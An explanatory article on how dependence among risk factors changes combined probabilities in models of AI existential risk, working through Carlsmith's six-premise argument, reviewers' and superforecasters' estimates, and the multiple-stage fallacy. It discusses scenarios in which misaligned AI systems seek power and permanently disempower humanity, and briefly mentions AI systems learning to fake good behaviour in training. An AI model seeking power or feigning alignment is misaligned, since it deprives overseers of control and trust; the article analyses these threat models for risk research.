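# Representing dependence among factors in quantitative models of AI existential risk

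## How dependence changes a combined probability

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People who work on the subject often state a personal probability for it, informally called P(doom). One person may use the term to mean extinction before 2100, and another to mean a permanent loss of human control at any date. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in comfort but have no real influence over civilization's future. An estimate means little unless its author says which of these endpoints it covers and by what date.

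An AI existential catastrophe has never happened, so its probability can't be estimated from past frequencies. Many forecasters therefore break the question into factors, which are events or conditions whose separate probabilities go into the larger estimate. A factor might be a premise in an argument, a safeguard that could stop a catastrophe, or a question in a forecasting tournament. One reason to use factors is that evidence usually bears on a single step. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that support for one step does not automatically carry over to the whole pathway, so an AI system's exceptional score on a cognitive test can't replace an argument that nobody would manage to intervene. Another reason is that two people can compare their separate numbers to find where they disagree. Joe Carlsmith, who builds his estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) from a chain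 of six premises, says he offers probabilities mostly to communicate his best guesses and to make disagreement more productive, and he asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative.

A model that splits a risk into factors must also combine their probabilities, and the same individual probabilities can produce very different totals depending on how the factors relate to one another.

### Marginal and conditional probabilities

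Suppose a catastrophe happens only if two safeguards both fail. Safeguards related in this way are called safety layers. Each has a 50% chance of failing. That 50% is a marginal probability, which is the probability of one factor with no assumption about the others.

Let A be the failure of the first safeguard and B the failure of the second. The chain rule of probability gives the chance that both fail:

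P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The last term is the conditional probability of B, meaning its probability given that A has occurred. Two factors are independent if learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. In that case P(B | A) equals P(B), and the chance of a double failure is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Dependence is positive when one factor makes the other more likely and negative when it makes the other less likely.

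The chain rule holds for any number of events, whether or not they are independent. For three events, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B). The objection "these factors aren't independent, you can't just multiply them" is therefore wrong when each probability is conditional on the earlier events. Multiplying becomes an error when someone estimates P(B) in isolation and uses it where P(B | A) belongs.

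It is easy to enter an unconditional probability where a model needs a conditional one. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, comments on a model in which humanity survives if any one of four things happens: science hits a barrier before AI becomes extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, the powerful systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The model correctly applies the chain rule, multiplying four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the failures before it. If each is 50%, the result is 6.25%. Grossi doubts that 50% is sensible for the last one, because some ways of overseeing a powerful AI system rely on other AI systems with harmless goals, and these would be unavailable once the third safeguard had failed. If they made up half of oversight's chance of success, its chance of failure would rise from 50% to 75%,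 and the result would become 9.375%. That is an increase of half, although Grossi puts it at roughly a third. The exact figures rest on spreading probability evenly over options one knows nothing about, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial. The correction doesn't depend on that principle, because 50% may be a fair estimate of how likely oversight is to fail in general but still be wrong for the case where the AI systems already have harmful goals.

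Grossi makes the same point with a castaway whom either of two shipping companies might rescue. If each has a 50% chance of sending a boat, multiplying the chances of no boat gives a 25% chance that nobody comes. But suppose the second company can learn about the castaway only by picking up a distress signal or by meeting a boat from the first company. If the first company sends nothing, the second can learn only from the signal, so the chance that it also sends nothing is above 50%, and the chance that nobody comes is above 25%.

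### What the marginal probabilities leave open

Suppose that an analyst has only the marginal probabilities and no idea how the factors relate. Some limits still apply. Both safeguards can't fail more often than the less failure-prone of the two fails on its own. And if the two probabilities of failure add up to more than 100%, the failures have to overlap by at least the excess. Together these limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

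max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If two safeguards each fail half the time, the probability that both fail can be anywhere from 0 to 50%, depending on how their failures are related. It is 50% if they always fail together, in which case the second safeguard adds no protection, and 0% if exactly one of them fails every time. Assuming independence gives 25%, but the marginal probabilities alone provide no reason to prefer that value to any other in the range.

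The ratio between the fully dependent and independent answers grows with more factors and smaller probabilities. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, and a catastrophe that requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.0000000001. If the techniques always fail together, it is 0.1, a billion times higher, even though the ten individual probabilities are the same. The independent figure is also close to the lowest value the joint probability could take. An analyst who assumes independence for a joint failure of this sort can therefore overstate the risk by only a negligible amount, but can understate it enormously.

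*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of a long series of required events to get 0.4%. It advises readers who think that some of the events are so highly correlated as to be "essentially coterminous" to keep the probability of the least likely one and set the others to 100%. This gives the upper Fréchet bound for the group, though the paper doesn't use that name. The method suits factors that either all happen or all fail to happen. The paper's example is progress in robot bodies and in computing hardware, for someone who thinks that either would bring the other. For more loosely linked factors, the bound is too high, and one has to estimate the probability of the second event given that the first has happened. That estimate will usually lie between the second event's marginal probability and 100%.

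### A hidden common cause

Suppose the failure rates of the two safeguards depend on whether making advanced AI safe is hard or easy. Nobody knows yet which it is, and the two are equally likely. Each safeguard fails 90% of the time if it is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. Given either difficulty, the two failures are independent.

Each safeguard's marginal probability of failure is still 50%, the average of 90% and 10%. But both safeguards fail 81% of the time in the hard state (0.9 × 0.9) and 1% of the time in the easy state (0.1 × 0.1), so the overall probability that both fail is the average, 41%. Multiplying the marginal probabilities would have given 25%.

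If both safeguards fail 41% of the time and the first fails 50% of the time, the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed is 0.41 / 0.50, or 82%. Neither safeguard affects the other, but the first failure is evidence about the state of the world. Nine out of ten failures happen in the hard state, so an observer who sees one should raise the probability of that state from 50% to 90%. The second safeguard then fails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, which is also 82%. The hidden state is a common cause, a third factor that influences several others and so makes them more likely to occur or fail together.

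The extra 16 percentage points are the variance of the failure probability across the two states. The probability is 40 points above its average in one state and 40 points below in the other, and the square of 0.4 is 0.16. In general, when two safeguards share the same failure probability in each state, the chance that both fail is the square of the average plus the variance across states. The less an analyst knows about the shared condition, the larger this variance and the larger the error from assuming independence. If the failure probabilities in the two states were 55% and 45%, the correction would be only a quarter of a percentage point, which is small enough to ignore.

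Adding safeguards of the same kind reduces risk less than it would if their failures were independent. In this example, three safeguards all fail together 36.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% if they were independent. With ten safeguards, the figures are about 17% and 0.1%. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the hard state, where each new safeguard reduces it by only a tenth.

Carlsmith describes something very close to the simplified hard-or-easy state. He notes that safety-relevant properties, such as how easy it is to make AI systems behave as intended, can be correlated across systems even if their developers never coordinate. Dung and Mai look for more specific common causes, which are conditions under which a safety technique might fail. For instance, if AI systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour, several training methods could fail at once. Their analysis is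 theoretical, and they call it exploratory.

Safety engineers often write the common cause as a separate term. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, does so for two protective barriers. Let q_cc be the probability that some shared mechanism defeats both, and let q₁ and q₂ be their separate probabilities of failure when no such mechanism is at work. Then

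P(both fail) = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

If two barriers each have a 1% chance of failing independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. Adding a shared mechanism that has a one in a thousand chance of disabling both raises the total to about 0.11%, eleven times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the shared mechanism. This example illustrates the paper's warning that redundancy does not imply independence. Two barriers are less exposed to a common cause if they rely on different technologies, signal paths or power sources.

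Factors can be dependent without a hidden third factor, because one can act directly on another, as with the castaway's boats. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for an AI model said to lack dangerous hacking abilities. The scoring method it discusses treats the sub-claims as mutually independent, which keeps the arithmetic simple. But the decision whether to take the model offline would depend on what incident monitoring had reported, so a monitoring failure makes a failure to shut the model down more likely. A Bayesian network, a diagram that joins factors by arrows and gives each a table of conditional probabilities, can represent both direct links and common causes.

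Dependence can also come solely from how the factors are defined. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied language models that first sort network traffic into broad categories and then identify the type of attack. In an early version, errors at the two stages had an average correlation of 0.78. The second label merely renamed the first in all 20,958 samples that Li checked, so one error practically guaranteed the other. When the second task was properly separate, the average fell to 0.30. To explain the remaining correlation, Li compared pairs of stages run on the same model with pairs run on different models. Sharing a model did not materially increase the correlation, and Li concludes that some traffic samples are difficult for any model. This is an empirical example of the hard-or-easy state, although the data cover only six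 models, two datasets and a narrow task. Premises in an argument about AI risk can overlap as Li's labels did, and much of their apparent agreement then comes only from their wording.

### Which way the error runs

So far the catastrophe has required both safeguards to fail. Suppose that it takes only one failure. The hidden state now pushes the answer in the opposite direction:

| How the two failures relate | Both fail | At least one fails |
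|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0% | 100% |
| Independent | 25% | 75% |
| Hidden hard or easy state | 41% | 59% |
| Always together | 50% | 50% |

In every row, an average of one safeguard fails. Positive dependence doesn't change that average, but it makes failures more likely to occur together, so there are more cases where two safeguards fail and more where none do.

Positive dependence raises the risk above the figure calculated under independence when catastrophe requires several factors together, and lowers it below that figure when any one of several routes is enough.

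If five separate routes to catastrophe each have a 10% probability and are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With dependence, that chance can be as low as 10%, if all five always occur together, or as high as 50%, if no two ever do. For example, if there is a 20% chance that the routes are open at all, and each then has an independent 50% chance of occurring, each route still has a marginal probability of 10%, but the chance of at least one is about 19%, less than half the figure for independent routes. Adding the probabilities, as people sometimes do with lists of threats, gives 50%, which is right only when the routes exclude one another. The three endpoints that Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish can overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some futures more than once.

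Reliability engineers have long known the rule in other words. A series system works only if every component works, and a parallel system works if any component does. Huseby and Dahl, in lecture slides for a University of Oslo course, prove that when components tend to work or fail together, a wrong assumption of independence makes a series system look less reliable than it is. The companion inequality for parallel systems runs the other way and makes them look more reliable than they are. Li proves the same pair of results for failures and puts measured numbers on them. With two stages that each fail 5% of the time and a correlation of 0.298, the chance that at least one fails drops from 9.75% to 8.3%, and the chance that both fail climbs from 0.25% to 1.67%, nearly seven times the independent figure. (Li did not build a system in which both had to fail; the second figure is a calculation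 from the measured correlation.)

Both proofs need a condition called association. Roughly, any two quantities that can only go up as more failures occur must never be negatively correlated with each other. A single hidden state satisfies this condition if the hard state makes every failure more likely and the failures are otherwise independent. With three or more factors, positive correlation between each pair is not enough, so checking factors two at a time cannot show that the rules hold. Li cites a case in which every pair is positively correlated and yet at least one failure occurs 96% of the time. Under the rule, it should be lower than the 87.5% expected under independence. This happens if all three factors fail together 27% of the time, each fails alone 23% of the time, and none fails the remaining 4%. Each factor then fails half the time, and each pair fails together 27% of the time,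 a little above the 25% expected under independence. The rule for joint failure can also break. If three factors each fail half the time and every pair fails together 26% of the time, all three can fail together as little as 10% of the time, compared with 12.5% under independence.

Dependence can also be negative, which reverses both halves of the rule. Carlsmith describes how a harmful but survivable AI incident could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. An early failure would then make a later one less likely, and multiplying the marginal probabilities would overstate the chance of both. He also gives reasons why this correction might not happen, such as very rapid progress in AI. It's not obvious which effect would be larger, and the marginal probabilities don't help determine this.

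Most estimates of AI risk combine the two structures, with several routes to catastrophe and several things that must go wrong along each. The effects of dependence then partly cancel. Suppose there are two routes, each requires two safeguards to fail, and all four safeguards depend on the same hard-or-easy state. If all four are treated as independent, each route has a probability of 25% and the total is 44%. An analyst who accounts for the common cause within each route, which raises each route's probability to 41%, but still treats the routes as independent of each other, gets a total of 65%. The correct total is 49%, so the partial correction produces a larger error than assuming full independence.

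### Four things called correlation

"Correlation" has four meanings in discussions of AI risk, and evidence for one kind is often not evidence for another. It can refer to a relationship among events in the world, one person's beliefs, different people's answers, or the uncertain inputs of a simulation. The combined probability for the two safeguards can be 41% instead of 25% under all four meanings, which is probably part of why people confuse them.

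Li measured correlation between events. This requires repeated cases, in which researchers can count how often two things fail together and compare that with how often each fails. They can get such counts for failures of AI safeguards but not for existential catastrophes.

For an event that happens at most once, a forecaster has only beliefs to work with, and dependence is how much one belief should change when another does. The hard-or-easy example is of this kind. Whether AI safety is hard is presumably a fixed fact, and someone who already knew the answer would learn nothing about the second safeguard from the failure of the first. The 82% applies to someone who does not know. Two well-informed people can therefore hold different conditional probabilities for the same pair of factors without either being mistaken. Carlsmith warns that people may find it difficult to imagine properly what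 they would think if the earlier premises were true, and may end up treating premises as less correlated than they are. A forecaster who accepts the hard-or-easy picture but raises the probability of the second failure from 50% to only 60% will arrive at 30% for both failures, rather than 41%.

Survey answers can be correlated across people even when each person believes the factors are independent. Imagine a pessimist who thinks each of two safeguards has a 90% chance of failing and an optimist who thinks each has a 10% chance, both convinced that the failures are independent. Their answers to the two questions are perfectly correlated, yet neither person would change their estimate for the second safeguard after seeing the first one fail. Averaging the answers to each question and then multiplying gives a 25% chance that both safeguards fail, while multiplying each person's answers and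 then averaging gives 41%. The second method in effect treats the disagreement as if it were uncertainty about a hidden state. That is reasonable if the two people disagree about how hard the problem is, but much less so if one of them is just gloomier about everything or read the questions differently.

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose an analyst thinks the failure probability of each of two safeguards is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. If the program draws a separate value for each safeguard, the average chance that both fail is 25%. If it draws one value and uses it for both, the average is 41%. Each input has the same marginal distribution in both versions, so a reader who checks only the ranges of the inputs won't see the difference. The direction of the error depends on the correlations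 here too. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) compares a simulation with independent inputs against the highest probability of a safety violation that the known facts allow. With no information about how the inputs were related, the simulation's estimate was below that worst case. When the experiment imposed medium or high positive correlation on the inputs, the worst case shrank, and the same simulation overstated the risk and raised too many false alarms.

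## Carlsmith's chain of six premises

Joe Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds research on AI risk. He estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 in which humanity permanently loses power to AI systems it can't control. He uses a premise chain, an argument in which each step has a probability conditional on the earlier ones.

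The chain is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they have a reasonably accurate model of what they could do with power over people. The danger comes from misaligned APS systems, which would seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives.

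| | Premise (by 2070) | Probability if all earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
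| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. A later deadline would raise this figure. Assuming that APS systems will arrive would raise it to 7.9%, because the result is then divided by the first premise's 0.65. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not change the six numbers.

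Carlsmith bases the first probability on his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report, and invites readers to substitute theirs. He gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false, to cover worlds where collections of specialised systems do most of the work and there is little need for one that plans and is strategically aware. The third premise compares systems that behave well in the situations they actually encounter with misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith expects full alignment to be very difficult, but he finds this comparison much harder to judge. Developers can test systems and restrict what they can do, which counts against the premise.

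Carlsmith gives the fourth premise 65% largely because of the second and third. If misaligned systems are tempting to deploy, he expects the less responsible developers to deploy them and others to feel pressure to follow. Warning shots, early and smaller failures that could alert people in time, lower his estimate. He puts the fifth premise below even odds because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the disempowerment of everyone. He says he hasn't thought much about the sixth.

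### How much dependence the numbers contain

Carlsmith's six probabilities are conditional, so multiplying them doesn't assume that the premises are independent.

If the six figures were marginal probabilities, they would show only that the chance of all six premises being true is between 0 and 40%, the smallest of the six. (The lower limit would be above zero only if the figures added up to more than 500%, and they add up to 385%.) Carlsmith's claim would also be different, because a marginal probability of 40% for premise 5 would mean a 40% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070, whereas the chance implied by his chain is 5.4%.

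The opposite mistake is to work out the marginal probabilities correctly and then multiply them as if they were independent. Suppose for simplicity that no premise can be true unless the earlier ones are. The marginal probabilities are then the running products in the table, from 65% down to 5.1%. Multiplying those six gives 0.0026%, about two thousand times less than the correct answer, because each marginal probability already accounts for the chance that an earlier premise is false.

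One link between premises can be inferred from Carlsmith's appendix, where he shortens the argument to three premises and drops the one about incentives. His probability for the alignment premise then falls from 40% to 35%, because a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive without strong incentives. Both figures hold only if the premise has a probability of about 15% in worlds where the incentives are weak (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). The shorter chain multiplies 65%, 35% and 20% to get 4.6%. It should give a probability at least as high as the longer chain's, since it has one fewer condition, but Carlsmith rounds both to 5%.

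A condition that no premise mentions is harder to account for. Suppose the world's response to early AI failures will be either competent or incompetent, with equal probability once the first three premises are true. Premise 4 has a 40% probability if the response is competent and 90% if it is incompetent. For premise 5, the probabilities are 10% and 70%. These average to Carlsmith's estimates of 65% for premise 4 and 40% for premise 5. But if premise 4 is true, the probability that the response is incompetent rises to 69%, which raises the probability of premise 5 to 52%. A forecaster who overlooked this and entered 40% for premise 5 would get an overall probability of 5.1% instead of 6.6%.

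These numbers are only an illustration, but several people who commented on the report had a similar common cause in mind. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in his review that much of the report's optimism depends on warning shots or correlates with them, and that suitable warning shots could fail to occur in many ways. Neel Nanda wanted a separate premise for warning shots.

Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argued that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking of revising premise 5 to reflect a stronger correlation between the two outcomes. Raising only that premise's probability, from 40% to 80%, would bring the total to 10.3%. That happens to match his later estimate of over 10%, though his note gives no reason for the increase.

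Carlsmith gives the first three premises a joint probability of 20.8%. Dependence among the last three cannot raise the probability of all six above that figure, even if the first three made the rest certain. An estimate above 20.8% therefore requires a higher joint probability for the first three premises than Carlsmith gives.

Soares suspects that if the first surprising steps of an argument come true, some underlying force probably makes the later ones likely too. Carlsmith agreed and suggested three candidates: a fast or concentrated jump in AI capabilities, general incompetence in how civilisation responds, and the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that the risk is very high, is right about most things to do with AI. The first two are conditions in the world, while the third mainly connects beliefs. Carlsmith thinks the ease of alignment, the timing of advanced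 AI and the quality of society's response have little to do with one another in the world itself. But someone who saw Yudkowsky proved right about one of them would have reason to trust him more about the others.

### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft, and twelve of them, two anonymously, allowed it to publish their probabilities. In the table below, "product" is a reviewer's probabilities for the premises multiplied together, and "stated" is the overall probability the reviewer gave, which didn't have to come from the premises. All figures are percentages.

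| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
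| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 1.7 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | none | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | – | below 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

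Excluding Carlsmith, the middle of the group lies between 2% and 3.5%, but the highest total is several million times the lowest. Much of that range comes from David Thorstad, who assigns probabilities of 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5.

People can reach similar totals for quite different reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel both estimate about half a percent. Aschenbrenner gives premises 2, 3 and 4 the same probabilities as Carlsmith. His total is a tenth of Carlsmith's because he expects APS systems later, thinks people could correct misaligned ones fairly easily, and suspects that the values of any that escaped correction would be only subtly wrong. Garfinkel also expects APS systems later, but he disagrees most with Carlsmith about premise 3, since he finds it plausible that developers could simply select for systems that don't seek power. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel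 would need to debate different premises with each other than either would with Carlsmith, which is a good reason to publish the estimate for each premise as well as the total.

Two reviewers gave overall risk estimates well above the product of their premise probabilities. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Soares first used Carlsmith's three-premise version, multiplying 85%, 95% and 95% to get 77%. He then tried the six premises off the cuff and got 69%. He said his real estimate was higher than either, partly because catastrophe could happen in ways the premises exclude. He also thought he had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, the tendency of long chains to produce answers that are too low, and Kokotajlo raised the same worry.

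### The superforecasters' run

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the six premises to 21 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The forecasters first gave their probabilities alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added judgements. Everyone could update in a final round in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the final medians as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%.

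The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. Through premise 4, these differences nearly cancel. The superforecasters' medians imply about a 10% chance that misaligned AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with 13.5% for Carlsmith. Including premise 5 lowers these probabilities to 0.5% and 5.4%. So nearly all of the disagreement about the total comes from whether a disaster on that scale would grow into permanent disempowerment, and whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers the second question largely ethical and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% for premise 6 with his 95% raises the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

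The superforecasters also estimated the probability of the whole chain directly, and the median was 1%, five times the product of the medians for the individual premises. They may have underestimated the dependence between the premises when they took them one at a time, but medians can also produce such a gap when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters each estimate two premises. The first gives 90% and 40%, the second 40% and 90%, and the third 40% and 40%. The median for each premise is 40%, and the product of the medians is 16%. But the forecasters' own products are 36%, 36% and 16%, with a median of 36%. Finding out whether the superforecasters were inconsistent requires comparing each person's product with their direct estimate.

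Superforecasters' answers to a separate set of questions implied a somewhat higher risk over a longer period. The median superforecaster put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 at 40%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, given AGI by 2070, at 6%. Multiplying the two medians, as if one person held both beliefs, gives a 2.4% chance of both events. This isn't directly comparable with the 1%, because the deadline is 130 years later and the definitions differ. Carlsmith notes that the 40% for AGI and the 80% for APS systems are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but he isn't sure the difference justifies so large a gap.

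Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response, and he gave no new number. The reviewers' written arguments hadn't changed his view much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he does. But he accepted that if higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, their low estimates should make him less confident.

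### Catastrophe and survival as the thing to explain

In Carlsmith's chain, six things must all happen for a catastrophe, and humanity is safe from this particular scenario if any one of them doesn't. Soares objects that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. To show what an argument built that way would look like, he lists three requirements for humanity to survive to 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. A person trying to be suitably uncertain might give them 50%, 75% and 60%. The product is a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. (Soares says that these aren't his own numbers.)

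Carlsmith's appendix does contain versions of his argument in positive terms, in which humanity avoids the catastrophe if APS systems aren't feasible, or the incentives are weak, and so on. These versions give a 95% chance of safety, but they subtract each of the original probabilities from 100%, so the totals are bound to agree. Soares wants to compare two separate chains, one with the requirements for catastrophe and one with the requirements for survival. Carlsmith answered that he had written the positive versions mainly for readers who feel that caution means giving any claim a low probability.

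His main reply was that Soares's calculation depends on all three requirements being strictly necessary, and he thinks they "pretty clearly" aren't. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that isn't very competent might still solve the problem if it turns out to be easy. If humanity were certain to survive with all three requirements met and had a 50% chance otherwise, its total chance of survival would be 61%. Both chains give a lower bound on the risk, but Soares's much higher bound holds only to the extent that survival is impossible without each of his requirements.

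Carlsmith also denied that a forecaster is free to choose which side gets the long list of requirements. Some claims do require many separate things to happen, and his example is a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Multiplying several small probabilities is the right method for such a claim. He says a good argument should contain as many steps as the claim has, and if some underlying factor drives several of them, that factor should become a premise. Soares accepted that only some arguments have this form, but he still held that survival has the long list of requirements.

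That disagreement rests partly on what people would do after a near miss. Soares expects society to waste any warning it gets, and he cites the coronavirus pandemic, which in his view did little to make governments restrict dangerous research on viruses. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he thought that an AI system that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that such an event might change things, but he thought it very unlikely, because a system able to kill that many people could probably kill everyone. They therefore disagree about how much the truth of premise 4 should raise the probability of premise 5, and rewriting the argument as one about survival wouldn't settle that.

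Eli Lifland (2022) raises a related objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Good board game players often aim for positions from which they are confident of winning. He thinks forecasters should similarly ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which nobody will deploy an AI system that could disempower it, rather than how likely humanity is to avoid a given catastrophe. He thinks the second question leads people to imagine one particular system or group of systems and forget how many developers there could be. If safety requires every developer to refrain from deploying such a system, the right probability for a premise might be very high, but people hesitate to give such a high number because it feels overconfident.

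Carlsmith replied that asking about the best outcomes is too broad for his purpose, because it would bring in the misuse of well-behaved AI systems, mediocre futures with no obvious disaster, and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that a state in which nobody deploys disempowering systems is important, and that his report could perhaps have said so more prominently. Lifland conceded that unrelated risks were outside the report's scope, but pointed out that a state can be stable enough to prevent catastrophe without being near the best possible.

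Carlsmith's wording already covers the case of many developers, because premise 4 is true if *some* deployed systems cause the damage, no matter whose they are. Lifland is concerned with how people are likely to reason when they read it, but he offers no experiment comparing the two ways of asking. He used Carlsmith's six premises himself and got 30%, so the framing doesn't force a low estimate.

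### Routes outside the chain

A catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false, so the product is a lower bound on the total risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith gives some examples. Someone might build misaligned APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Developers might accidentally deploy a misaligned system that didn't look attractive to use. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. In his replies to Soares, he adds that alignment might be easy and people might still get it wrong.

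Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for all such routes, raising his original estimate to 6% or 7%, though he calls the adjustment "especially unprincipled". A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced the report, objected that even the adjusted estimate implies well over 90% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter thought was far too high.

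The chain can show roughly where extra risk would have to come from. Carlsmith's figures give a 35% chance that APS systems aren't feasible by 2070, a 13% chance that they are feasible but the incentives are weak, and a 31% chance that the incentives are strong but alignment isn't much harder than misalignment. Failures of the last three premises add little, because almost any catastrophe from power-seeking would involve enormous damage and the loss of human control.

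Suppose that all of the extra one or two points comes from the 44% of cases in which APS systems are feasible but premise 2 or 3 fails. The chance of catastrophe in those cases is then between 2% and 5%, compared with 25% when the first three premises are all true. This fits Carlsmith's remark that he'd be a lot less worried if he learned that one of his premises was false. A person who thought the risk in those cases was 20% would have to add nearly 9 points, for a total of 14%. How much risk the chain leaves out therefore depends on another conditional probability, the chance of catastrophe if a premise fails.

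Soares thinks the premises leave out more than Carlsmith allows. Carlsmith told him that he didn't think routes outside the premises accounted for anything close to half of the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe. If they accounted for exactly half, a chain that gives 5% would imply a total of 10%.

The chain also leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. Lifland put the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI at 35–40%, 5 to 10 percentage points above the product of his estimates for the six premises. An anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist, complained that Carlsmith's framing neglects correlations between catastrophes from human misuse and catastrophes from misaligned AI. If the same conditions make both more likely, adding separate estimates would overstate the total.

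## Whether multiplying stages gives answers that are too low

The idea of the multiple-stage fallacy, which worried Soares and Kokotajlo, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's reference page *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out his argument, beginning with a forecast about Donald Trump.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had got through four of them, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. Multiplying Silver's figures for the two remaining stages gives only 25%.

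Arbital accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in August. It places the mistake in the last two stages, where each 50% was supposed to be Trump's chance of success given that he had already passed the first four. If he had passed them, he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought. Keeping 50% for each of the first four stages but using the markets' 75% for the last two together gives 4.7%, three times the original product.

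This is only one forecast, and people remember it because the outcome was surprising. Traders in March also knew more than that Trump had four wins, since they had seen how he won and how his rivals were doing. The markets' 75% is therefore not quite the probability Silver should have given in August.

Yudkowsky's explanation is mainly psychological. Silver knew that the later probabilities had to be conditional. But imagining that Trump has won four stages changes a forecaster's picture of the world much less than watching him win them, so the conditional probabilities stay too close to the unconditional ones. If Yudkowsky is right, people underestimate positive dependence even when they try to allow for it.

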